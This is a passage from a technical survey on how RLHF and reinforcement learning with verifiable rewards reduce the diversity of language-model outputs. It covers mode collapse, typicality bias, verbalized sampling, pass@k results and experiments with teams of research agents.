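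Wen and colleagues tracked this with the entropy of the agents' methods. They sorted every idea into one of eleven families and, at each moment, took the share p of the agents that were working in each family. The entropy is

H = −Σ p log₂ p.

The entropy H is 0 bits if every agent uses the same family, and it increases as the agents spread more evenly across families. Calculating 2^H gives the equivalent number of equally popular families. The entropy stayed high in the team with directions and fell quickly in the other team.

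The second experiment is in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents looked for ways to train small models out of bad behaviour, such as helping with harmful requests that a user has disguised. Human researchers had written complete proposals for this problem. Some teams got a different proposal for each agent, some got one proposal for the whole team, and some got none.

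Teams given no proposal, one proposal or five performed about the same, and those with none finished slightly ahead. Teams with five proposals started with more variety, at 1.9 bits compared with 1.5 for teams with one, equivalent to 3.7 equally popular families instead of 2.8. That lead disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the search, all the teams were near 0.4 bits, or about 1.3 families out of a possible eight.

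| | Wen and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in a team | 9 | 5 |
| Teams per condition | 1 | 7 |
| What each agent received | A vague direction | A complete human proposal |
| Could agents see one another's results? | Yes | Yes |
| Variety of methods | Stayed higher than without directions | Extra variety gone after about 20 methods |
| Effect on the score | Faster and higher | None detected |

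Chen and colleagues also looked at ten bad behaviours without any human proposals and found that the breadth of a team's search was not associated with its performance. The variety of methods stayed roughly flat or declined slightly while the scores improved. This is weak evidence against variety, because they tracked the best score so far, which can never fall. On average, the teams reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of the search. The later, narrower work added less, but early gains are usually the easiest, whatever the variety.

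Chance could explain part of the difference between the two experiments. Wen and colleagues had only one team in each condition, and Cai and colleagues got scores from 68.3 to 100.0 across runs with the same setup. The error bands in the first experiment are probably too narrow, because they come from resampling individual agents, and agents that share findings aren't independent. The second experiment deserves more weight on this point because it had seven teams per condition.

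The kind of guidance also differed. An agent can try many ideas within a vague direction, but it can finish testing a specific proposal after a few attempts. Agents in the second experiment had instructions to implement the human proposal faithfully and improve it, but they could abandon it if another method clearly won after a fair test. They could also see a leaderboard, which would often have given them a reason to switch.

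Wen and colleagues had noticed a related problem during development. Agents did much worse when given a large pool of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance than when given vague directions. The pool was heavily skewed towards a few families of ideas, again including self-training, and many that sounded good didn't work.

The problems may have differed in how much variety they needed. The known methods for learning from a weak model had scored poorly, so the agents had a lot to gain from trying other approaches. For several of the bad behaviours, the published literature already pointed to one kind of training. On excessive agreement with users, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers. If the best known kind of training is the best overall, agents lose little by converging on it. On two of the ten behaviours, the agents still switched to another kind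 of training partway through, after it had begun to score better.

Long chats can't explain the convergence in the second experiment, because each agent started a fresh session for every new method and kept only a file of what it had tried. Clearing the chat in a similar way helped in Fork-and-Flush, but here the agents also read a shared literature survey, a forum and a leaderboard, all of which could lead a fresh session back to the same family of methods.

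Removing the forum doesn't clearly help. When Chen and colleagues removed it for one problem, the agents closed 17.1% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 23.3% with it. Each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs of the same setup differ by more than these two do.

The opposite results seem most likely to come from a combination of chance, the problem and how long the guidance stayed in force. If the duration matters, an operator should encourage variety throughout the search instead of only at the start. Chen and colleagues tried something like this on two behaviours, using a second model to reject any proposal it rated too predictable. With this filter, the agents scored as well as they did without it on one behaviour and better on the other. However, a separate audit of the resulting models' behaviour found that the filtered search had produced a much safer model in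 one case and a less safe one in the other.

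## How preference tuning narrows a model's answers

In the experiments above, agents with the same weights often made the same first choice of dataset, method or branch name. Pretraining explains some of this, since a model that learns from human writing will repeat what people commonly write. But base models, which have had no training after pretraining, usually give more varied answers than finished models do. Much of the narrowing comes later, when developers train the model to give answers that people like.

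### What the training optimises

Preference tuning usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples of good answers. People then choose the better of two answers to the same request. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices by giving each answer y a score R(y). Finally, they use reinforcement learning to raise the average score of the language model's answers. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

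If only the score mattered, the ideal result would be a model that always gives the one answer with the highest score. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. They maximise

average R(y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π(y) is the tuned model's probability of giving the answer y, and π_ref(y) is the starting model's. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the tuned model's answers. It is zero if the two models are identical and grows as they differ more. β sets the weight of the penalty.

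This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, examine what the solution implies for variety. If we divide the formula for one answer by the formula for another, Z cancels:

π*(a)/π*(b) = π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) × e^((R(a) − R(b))/β).

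Before tuning, the model favours playgrounds over sandals by 20 to 1 as a use for old tyres. If β is 0.1 and playgrounds score 0.3 higher than sandals, tuning multiplies those odds by e³, or about 20, to about 400 to 1. If the two ideas score the same, the odds stay at 20 to 1. Sandals would have to score 0.3 higher than playgrounds to become about as likely.

Small differences in score can therefore remove an idea almost completely. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a common value for β. At that value, a score gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds in favour of the better answer by more than 10^43, so no feasible number of copies would produce the slightly worse one. Perfect training would have the same result, so a better training algorithm wouldn't help. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly attributes the collapse to the goal of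 maximising average reward, which the penalty can counteract but not remove.

To remedy this, GX-Chen and colleagues give extra reward to good answers that the starting model rarely produces, just enough to offset their low starting probability. Sandals would get the extra 0.3. In their tests, this made the outputs of both language models and models that design molecules more varied without lowering quality.

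### Why equally good answers don't get equal scores

According to the formula, tuning shouldn't affect the odds between two equally good answers. Equal scores are normal in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which the next section covers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that tuning does affect these odds, because people prefer familiar text. Psychologists have long known that people tend to like things they have seen before and to believe statements that are easy to read. Raters with this typicality bias will score a conventional answer above an unusual one of the same quality.

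Zhang and colleagues measure how typical an answer is by its probability under the base model. They write the reward as

R(y) = quality(y) + α ln π_ref(y),

where α is the strength of the bias. (They also include a noise term, which is the same for all answers to a request and so changes nothing.) Putting this reward into the solution gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × e^(quality(y)/β).

The power is above one whenever α is positive, so probabilities that were high to begin with gain at the expense of low ones. Suppose that a base model has four equally good ideas for old tyres and that β is 0.1:

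| Idea | No bias | α = 0.1 (power of 2) | α = 0.3 (power of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playgrounds | 50% | 68% | 88% |
| Planters | 30% | 25% | 11% |
| Furniture | 15% | 6% | 0.7% |
| Sandals | 5% | 0.7% | 0.009% |
| Equivalent number of equally popular ideas | 3.1 | 2.2 | 1.5 |

With no bias, an operator needs 20 copies on average to get the first pair of sandals. With a power of 2 it takes about 146, and with a power of 4 more than 11,000.

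The table treats each idea as a single text, but the power applies to each text separately, which favours ideas that the model always words the same way. For example, two ideas might each have a probability of 50%, with one always worded the same way and the other worded in ten equally likely ways. Squaring the probability of each text gives 0.25 for the first idea and a total of 10 × 0.0025 = 0.025 for the second, so the odds go from even to 10 to 1 in favour of the first.

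To check for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public set of human ratings, where both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters still tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on the base model used to measure typicality. Some of this preference may be good judgment, since equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing may also be more typical.

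The estimates also can't be used directly in the formula, because they use the log-probability per token, while the formula uses that of the whole answer. If one 100-token proposal is 20 times as likely as another, their log-probabilities differ by only 0.03 per token. With α at 0.57, the likelier proposal's reward is about 0.017 higher. That multiplies the odds by 1.2 if β is 0.1 and by 5.5 if β is 0.01. So the direction of the effect is fairly well supported, but its size depends heavily on β and on the length of the answers.

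### Asking for several answers with their probabilities

Raising the probabilities of whole answers to a power greater than one favors the most likely answers, just as lowering the temperature favors the most likely tokens. Raising the temperature tends to spoil the text before it restores the lost variety.

Zhang and colleagues change the prompt instead. In their method, verbalized sampling, they ask the model for, say, five jokes about coffee, each with its probability. They can also ask for only answers with a probability below 0.10. They reason that tuning favours the typical response to a request. The typical response to a request for one joke is a familiar joke, while the typical response to a request for a distribution of jokes is a spread of different ones, perhaps close to what the base model learned.

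In one test, models asked directly to name a US state mostly answered California or Texas. When Claude 4 Sonnet instead listed states with a probability for each, its average probabilities over ten trials were close to each name's frequency in a large collection of training text.

On poems, stories and jokes, the method scored 1.6 to 2.1 times as high for diversity of meaning as asking for one answer at a time. Large models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much as small ones. People also rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

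| Task | One answer per request | Five answers per request | Five answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the gain came from asking for several at once. The probabilities mattered more for poems and stories. The basic version of the method lowered quality somewhat, though less in larger models. In the larger models, versions that added a reasoning step or used several turns avoided the loss.

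Variety also improved training data. Zhang and colleagues had two models invent 1,000 mathematics questions with each prompting method, then trained small models on worked solutions to them. Without this training, the small models averaged 32.8% on three mathematics tests. Training on questions requested singly lowered the average to 30.6%, while questions requested in lists raised it to 34.3% and those from verbalized sampling raised it to 36.1%.

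*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports less success with verbalized sampling. On simple questions with many right answers, it compared the method with a plain request for all the answers the model could give. After 100 answers, GPT-4o had reached 93% coverage with the plain request and 78% with the original verbalized-sampling prompt. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92% and 89%. Asking for probabilities seems unnecessary if the aim is to list known possibilities.

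A varied list of ideas isn't enough for an operator with a thousand copies, because every copy might write the same list and then pursue the first item. The operator could simply add a program that picks one item at random from each copy's list, according to the stated probabilities, so that the random draw is between ideas instead of words.

### A forum post and its correction

A mode is a peak in a distribution, and the term mode collapse originally described image generators that learned to produce only a few kinds of picture. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a forum post from the AI safety company Conjecture, applied the term to language models. It compared davinci, the base version of OpenAI's GPT-3, with text-davinci-002, a version tuned to follow instructions.

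When asked whether bugs are real, the tuned model said almost identically each time that the question has no single answer. It often gave one token more than 99% probability of coming next. If a sentence was changed halfway through, the text usually drifted back to the same ending. A temperature of 1.4 made little difference to the answers, and 1.9 soon turned them into nonsense. When asked for a random number from 0 to 100, the tuned model strongly favoured 97, while the base model slightly preferred 42.

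The original title blamed RLHF, but OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. In a correction, the author admits to having repeated the assumption to dozens of people for months without anyone objecting. A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, explains that OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples. It reports more collapse in this model than in models trained with RLHF, some of which were even less predictable than base models. The original observations were sound, but the explanation was wrong, or at least too narrow. Raters' tastes could still have contributed, because they determined which samples counted as highly rated.

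The favourite numbers also don't fit the typicality account very well. Sharpening a distribution by raising its probabilities to a power never changes their order, but *Mysteries of mode collapse* reports that the tuned model's ranking of numbers seemed unrelated to the base model's, so tuning must have done something besides sharpening.

### Which stage of training narrows the answers

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained a small LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with RLHF. After each stage, the model wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at temperature 1.

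After RLHF, summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and embeddings. A third measure, which counts how often one summary contradicts another or follows from it, showed no meaningful difference. So the summaries may have become more uniform in wording and emphasis without losing variety in what they claimed. Kirk and colleagues also found no clear effect in initial tests on general instructions, possibly because their measures suit short texts.

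They also tried increasing β, which by the formula should keep the tuned model closer to its more varied starting point. Instead, the summaries of each post became even less varied, and their quality fell. The formula describes the ideal result of training, and real training can evidently produce a different one. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this when β is very small and the network can't represent the ideal distribution. Training then tends to settle on a few safe answers, even when many are equally good.

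Supervised fine-tuning may narrow a model's answers more than RLHF does. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems from Tulu 3, an open family of models with a published version for each training stage. Diversity was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, and 10.8% after preference training. About seven-tenths of the loss therefore came from supervised fine-tuning, in which the model only imitates examples. Raters' bias towards typical text doesn't directly explain that part of the loss.

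The chat format could be another cause. Tuned models receive each request inside special markers that show who is speaking. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that these markers considerably narrow a model's answers, even at high temperatures. With verbalized sampling, the final Tulu models stayed at around 30%, so they could still produce much of the variety that was lost with ordinary requests.

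### Random numbers, hiding places and poems

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the Llama 3.1 base models with four tuned versions. They first asked each model for a random integer from 0 to 10. The base models' answers were spread fairly evenly, but the tuned models' answers were at least about ten times further from an even spread, with 7 appearing far too often. Seven was also the base models' most common answer, so in this case tuning sharpened an existing preference.

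When the models wrote ten numbers in a row, some of the large tuned models spread their choices more evenly than the base model did because they avoided numbers they had already used. A random sequence of ten usually contains repeats. As with the product ideas, separate copies can't avoid each other's choices in this way.

West and Potts also had the models play 500 games of hide-and-seek, each with ten rounds. The opponent saw the model's probabilities and always searched the most likely hiding place. This resembles the problem of spreading copies over possible approaches, because only an even spread does well. The score was wins minus losses as a percentage of rounds, and a player that chose every hiding place with equal probability would score 71. The large base model scored 51, the version with supervised fine-tuning alone scored 6, and Meta's own tuned version scored −38.

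In the last test, which was closer to invention, three of the large models each wrote five four-line poems on each of four topics, and people compared the poems in pairs. A base-model poem won for originality on all four topics, but none won for pleasantness. People tended to prefer the pleasant poems (a rank correlation of 0.34), while their preferences were almost unrelated to originality (−0.08). If raters' preferences determine the reward, training will favour pleasantness and do little for originality. However, the test covered only four topics, and an original poem is not necessarily a good one.

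These base and tuned models are now old. Newer models still repeat themselves, as the later Hivemind measurements and gpt-5.6-sol's narrow first ideas showed. But those tests covered only finished models, so they can't separate the effect of preference tuning from the effects of other training stages.

### Counting only the answers that work

The main objection to all these results is that variety is useless if the answers are bad. A model that writes random tokens would score very well on most measures of diversity. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore count only variety among adequate answers, which they call effective semantic diversity.

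Most of their evidence comes from programs, which can be checked automatically. Each of 108 tasks described a kind of input, such as a list of groups of four numbers, and let the model decide what the program should do with it. Each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program was valid if it ran on every test input without an error and returned something. Two programs counted as the same if they gave identical outputs on all the test inputs, even if their code differed.

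By this measure, tuned models were more diverse than base models, and preference-tuned models were more diverse than those with supervised fine-tuning alone. On an ordinary embedding measure, the order was reversed. When Shypula and colleagues compared only the valid programs, the preference-tuned models repeated themselves more than the supervised fine-tuned ones. The preference-tuned models still scored higher on the first measure because many more of their programs were valid.

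The results for stories were similar, but this evidence is weaker because GPT-4.1 mini judged both the quality of the stories and how much they overlapped. It is also a tuned model, so it may have the same bias toward typical writing and score unusual stories lower.

The verdict can also depend on the number of samples, which was only 32. Imagine a base model whose attempts work 10% of the time and are spread evenly over 50 different working ideas. The tuned version works 90% of the time but has only eight working ideas, also equally likely. The expected number of different working ideas is then:

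| Attempts | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3.1 | 7.8 |
| 100 | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 1,000 | 43 | 8.0 |

The base model's working answers are always more varied than the tuned model's. But given the same number of attempts, the tuned model produces more distinct working ideas until about 87 attempts, after which the base model produces more. Shypula and colleagues raise a similar point about model size and suggest checking whether some models run out of new programs sooner as the number of samples grows.

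*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) formally distinguishes two ways a model's answers can narrow. It calls a shift of probability from failures to successes successful learning, and uses the term mode collapse only for narrowing among the successes. Both can happen at once, and a single diversity score can't show how much each contributed.

For invention, the best measure is how many different working ideas an operator can expect from the copies they are able to run and check. If a computer does the checking, a base model's many failures use up only computing time, and its wider range may justify that. If every proposal needs a laboratory experiment, or if the problem is so hard that a base model almost never produces a working attempt, a tuned model will usually be better.

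Even this measure treats all working ideas as equally valuable. On an open problem, people have probably tried the typical approaches already, so most of the value is in unusual ones. If the only approach that works has a probability of one in a thousand before tuning, a thousand copies have a 63% chance of trying it at least once. If tuning squares the probabilities, as in the middle column of the tyre example, the approach's probability falls to about three in a million, and the chance that any copy tries it falls to 0.3%. To return to its original probability with β at 0.1, the approach would need a quality score about 0.6 higher than the usual approaches get. Raters will give it that score only if they can see that it is better, which is hard with an untested idea.

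## How reinforcement learning on reasoning changes the range of solutions

Developers usually turn a language model into a reasoning model through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They train it on tasks where a program can check the result, for example by comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the known one or by running code against a set of tests. An unusual method that works earns the same reward as a familiar one, and raters' taste for typical text can't affect the reward. Even so, RLVR often makes some working methods rare. Researchers disagree about how much the model loses, and about whether it also gains solutions it couldn't reach before.

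### Attempts, rewards and updates

In the most common procedure, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the model writes a group of attempts at each problem, often eight. The checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0. The program then computes each attempt's advantage:

A = (reward − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If two of the eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. The program adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the successful attempts a little more likely and those in the failed attempts a little less likely. Then it samples attempts at new problems from the updated model. The checker usually tests only the final answer, so a bad step in a successful attempt also becomes more likely.

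If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. The rewards for that problem then have no effect on the weights. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that these are the problems from which the model has most to learn. When each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of eight contains both successes and failures with probability

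1 − (1 − p)^8 − p^8.

That probability is 99% when p is 0.5, 8% when p is 0.01, and less than 0.1% when p is 0.0001. So most of what the model learns comes from problems it can already solve some of the time.

### Why token entropy falls

Researchers often track how far the model has narrowed by its token entropy, H. To calculate H, they apply the entropy measure from the experiments with teams of agents to the probabilities p of the possible next tokens, using natural logarithms, and average the result over many answers.

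Suppose a model begins a certain proof by induction 80% of the time and by contradiction 20% of the time. The entropy of that choice is 0.50. If induction works better and training raises its share to 90%, the entropy falls to 0.33. If contradiction works better and training raises its share to 30%, the entropy rises to 0.61 and starts to fall only once contradiction's share passes 50%.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derived the general rule. For a small update,

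change in H ≈ −Cov(ln p, Δz),

where Δz is the change that training makes to a token's score. Entropy falls when training favours tokens that were already likely. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training, so entropy kept falling, and it fell fastest at the start. This is perhaps unsurprising, since a good model's likeliest next step is usually a sensible one. The rule holds up well in a later test: *Not All Entropy Is Equal* used it to predict the direction of the change between successive saved versions of a model, and the prediction was right in 42 of 44 cases. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces most of the fall to tokens with positive advantages, which are the ones in successful attempts.

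Cui and colleagues also fitted a formula that connects entropy with performance R:

R = −a e^H + b,

where a and b are constants. The model gains performance by using up entropy. When H reaches zero, it has only one way to continue at every token, and performance stops at b − a. Without some remedy, the early part of a training run would therefore predict its ceiling.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of such training, describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps, by which time it had stopped exploring. If the formula applied to that run, the agent had already made about two-thirds of the improvement it could make.

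However, the ceiling isn't fixed. Cui and colleagues slowed the fall in entropy by restricting updates on the few tokens with the highest covariance. verl's *Recipe*, a documentation page for the training software they used, reports average scores 2.0% above GRPO's for a model with 7 billion weights (7B) and 6.4% above for a 32B model. The formula also can't rank different training methods. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, one method drove entropy almost to zero in the first quarter of the run, and its 7B model still solved 71.0% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with 71.8% for GRPO.

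### How training breaks a tie

If two methods always earn the same reward, the ideal solution from the previous section leaves their relative odds unchanged. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (Li, Galhotra and Cardie, 2026) uses a simulation to show why real training doesn't. The simulated model chose among 300 responses, including two sets of 20 that represented two correct methods and began with equal probability. With infinitely large groups of attempts, the methods would have stayed equally likely. With groups of 8, 16 or 32, their probabilities diverged, generally more when the groups were smaller.

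A group might happen to contain five successes by the first method, two by the second and one failure. The update strengthens the first method more than the second, so the next group will probably contain more of it. Li and colleagues also ran 900 simulations, most of which began with one method somewhat less likely than the other. In 832 of them, a method became so rare within 1,000 steps that a group contained fewer than one example of it on average. The method recovered in the next 200 steps in only 2.6% of those runs.

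The example of the jar of coloured balls applies here too, but the result is worse for a group of copies. When agents work separately, chance pushes some towards red and others towards blue. A chance event during training changes the weights that all the copies share, so it pushes every copy towards the same colour.

### Pass@k and curves that cross

To measure how much a model can solve in many attempts, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over a set of problems. For a problem with success probability p, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)^k, the same as for k copies that share one p. Since p is unknown, researchers sample n attempts, with n at least as large as k, and count the c correct ones. Their estimate for the problem is

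1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n are all wrong. For example, if one of four attempts is correct, three of the six possible pairs miss it, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.5. Simply using 1/4 for p would give 0.44, and estimates made that way are too low on average.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k for large k. For example, a base model might solve each of ten problems with probability 0.05 per attempt. After training, it might solve seven of them with probability 0.9 and be unable to solve the other three.

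| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 63% |
| 10 | 40% | 70% |
| 24 | 71% | 70% |
| 128 | 99.9% | 70% |

The curves cross at 24 attempts. The trained model's second attempt adds about six percentage points, and the next 126 together add less than one. Training raised the average chance of success from 0.05 to 0.63 and the intraclass correlation ρ from 0 to 0.73. An operator with both models could run 64 copies of each and score 98.9%, but the two groups would have different weights.

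The zeros in this example are a simplification. If 256 attempts at a problem all fail, that shows only that p is probably below 1.2%, so a million copies may still solve the problem.

### The 2025 result that started the dispute

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports crossings like this in real models. It compares base models with versions that other groups had trained with RLVR. For mathematics, the base models were Qwen2.5 at 7B, 14B and 32B and Llama 3.1 at 8B, tested on six sets of problems ranging from school word problems to competition questions. For programming and problems with pictures, the starting models had usually had some instruction training already.

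The models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models when each had a single attempt at a problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of university-level quantitative problems, the 32B base model was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

The base models could also solve most of the problems that the trained models could solve. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME competition, the 7B base model solved 23 at least once and the trained version solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes existing solutions more likely without adding new ones. By contrast, distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written reasoning, evidently can add solutions, since a small distilled model scored well above its base model at every k.

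Over hundreds of attempts, a base model might catch up by luck, reaching the right number through a faulty argument. To check, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school problems, those with a success rate below 5%. Each model had solved 25 of these. The base model had at least one valid argument for 24, and the trained model for 23. In a much smaller check on AIME problems, the base model had valid arguments for five of six and the trained model for four of six. The curves also crossed on programming tasks, where a program is very unlikely to pass every test by luck.

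Lower entropy explains only part of the loss of solutions. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature, which makes its choice of tokens more random, until its entropy matched the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

They also trained models themselves, and one of these runs shows when the loss happened. The scores are for competition problems that the model had not trained on:

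| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps brought most of the improvement in pass@1 and barely lowered pass@256. The next 300 raised pass@1 by about three points and lowered pass@256 by more than four. So the loss may come less from RLVR itself than from how long the model trains and what it trains on.

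### Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that pass@k overstates how well base models reason. Under their measure, CoT-Pass@K, an attempt is correct only if both the answer and the reasoning are right. By this measure, a 32B model trained with RLVR scored higher than its base model at every k up to 1,024.

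They also explain why rewarding correct answers can improve reasoning. Suppose that valid reasoning leads to the right answer with probability α and faulty reasoning with a smaller probability β. In a large group, an attempt with valid reasoning then has a positive expected advantage, proportional to α − β, and an attempt with faulty reasoning has a negative one. Each update therefore tends to make valid reasoning more likely, even though the checker evaluates only the answer. But the argument treats all valid reasoning alike, so it could hold even for a model that ends up with a single valid method.

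This result is in some tension with the hand checks by Yue and colleagues, who found few problems that the base model had solved by luck alone. Those checks covered few problems, while Wen and colleagues relied on an 8B model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, to judge the reasoning and checked some of its verdicts by hand. The programming results are harder to explain as luck, but the evidence on programming is also mixed, since Wen and colleagues cite another trained model that stayed ahead of its base model on recent problems.

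Which score is more useful depends on the problem. A proof needs a valid argument as well as a right answer, so CoT-Pass@K is closer to what an operator needs there. If the operator wants a molecule or a program that works, they can use it even if the model's reasoning was flawed.

### Training for longer, and training too long

Another reply is that the early experiments stopped too soon. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a model with RLVR for much longer and report strategies "inaccessible to base models, even under extensive sampling". Their explanation, as Wen and colleagues summarise it, is that earlier experiments stayed within one field, often mathematics, and ended before the model could really explore. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge losses in pass@k.

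Longer training also has a limit. *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*, from NVIDIA, which also developed ProRL, reports that after thousands of training steps the gains shrank and the model stopped improving or even began to decline. NVIDIA's next method, BroRL, samples more attempts per problem. This fits the simulation by Li and colleagues, in which larger groups of attempts generally kept equally good methods closer together. Larger groups are also more likely to include a first success on a hard problem.

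*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains how a model can gain new solutions while its pass@256 falls. Suppose one of eight attempts at a problem succeeds. If the true success rate is 1/8, the chance that 256 attempts all fail is (7/8)^256, or about one in 700 trillion. More training on that problem can't noticeably raise pass@256, but it still concentrates the model on the methods it happened to sample. Most updates in ordinary RLVR have this effect.

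A 7B model was trained on about 7,500 problems, with 20 passes through the set. Over the last 15 passes, its average pass@1 on two harder sets of test problems rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Chen and colleagues tracked 976 test problems individually to separate gains from losses. The base model solved 711 of them at least once in 256 attempts and never solved the other 265. By the end of training, the model could solve 38 of those 265 but could no longer solve 152 of the 711.

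Some of these changes are noise, but the losses are much better established than the gains. If p hasn't changed and there is one success in two batches of 256 attempts, it is equally likely to be in either batch, so a single new success is weak evidence of a gain. With five successes, the chance that they all fall in the later batch is only about 3%. Three of the 38 gains had at least five successes, while the base model had solved 32 of the 152 lost problems at least five times.

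A training experiment supports their explanation more directly. Chen and colleagues trained a version only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. The model can learn from these problems because the procedure gives each failure a fixed penalty instead of comparing it with the group's average. The penalty makes the wrong answers it tried less likely, which leaves more probability for all other answers.

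The full method, which concentrates training on problems with few or no successes, kept pass@256 at or slightly above the base model's on three of four tests. On the fourth, AIME 2025, pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of only three problems out of 30. Pass@1 rose substantially on all the larger tests. This is good evidence that training can improve a model's first attempts without narrowing the range of problems it can solve in 256 attempts. The evidence that training extends that range is weaker, and all of it comes from one training set and models of one size.

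### A few solutions from a teacher

Cai, Fang and colleagues tried to solve the problem of all-failed groups by giving the model solutions to imitate. In each of three rounds, they first sampled 256 attempts at each training problem to find those the model rarely or never solved. A stronger model then wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems. The researchers trained the original model to imitate these solutions, then applied ordinary RLVR.

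Averaged over five models of 7B or 8B and three tests, pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than for the base models. Plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points on average, but its effect varied widely by model and test. It lowered the Llama model's score from 73.6% to 55.4% on one test and raised a Qwen3 model's score from 12.2% to 36.7% on another.

Across the five models, there were 538 cases in which the base version failed to solve a problem within 256 attempts. The curriculum made 226 of these solvable, which would have left 312 unsolved. The actual total afterwards was 350, so the models must have lost the ability to solve about 38 problems that their base versions had solved. That is about six gains for every loss, compared with four losses for every gain in the overtraining experiment.

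Yet these gains don't show that reinforcement learning finds new methods by itself. The teacher supplied some of the methods, and Yue and colleagues had already found that learning from a stronger model can widen a model's range. Still, even a few dozen examples may be enough for the model to get its first successes on many related problems, which RLVR can then reinforce.

Some of the starting scores also look too low. The base version of DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B solved none of the 2024 AIME problems at the first attempt and only 15.2% of MATH500, a much easier set. Yet Wen and colleagues trusted this same model to judge mathematical reasoning. Perhaps it ran out of space or gave its answers in the wrong format. If so, part of the improvement came from learning to finish within the space allowed or to use the right format. Chen and colleagues suspect the same of some gains from short RLVR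 training.

### Changing weights at random

The narrowing may also depend on how training searches for better weights. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO with evolution strategies. Evolution strategies make a few dozen variants of the model by adding small random changes to all the weights, score each variant on the training problems, and move the model's weights towards the changes that scored well. Unlike GRPO, they don't adjust the probabilities of particular tokens.

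They first trained three models of 1.5B to 7B on school mathematics and tested each on six kinds of task. GRPO left the model below its base version at both k = 16 and k = 32 in 15 of the 18 comparisons. Evolution strategies usually preserved more of the range but improved the first attempt less. With the 3B Llama model, for example, the averages were:

| | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.1% | 78.6% |
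| GRPO | 47.1% | 77.0% |
| Evolution strategies | 45.9% | 80.4% |

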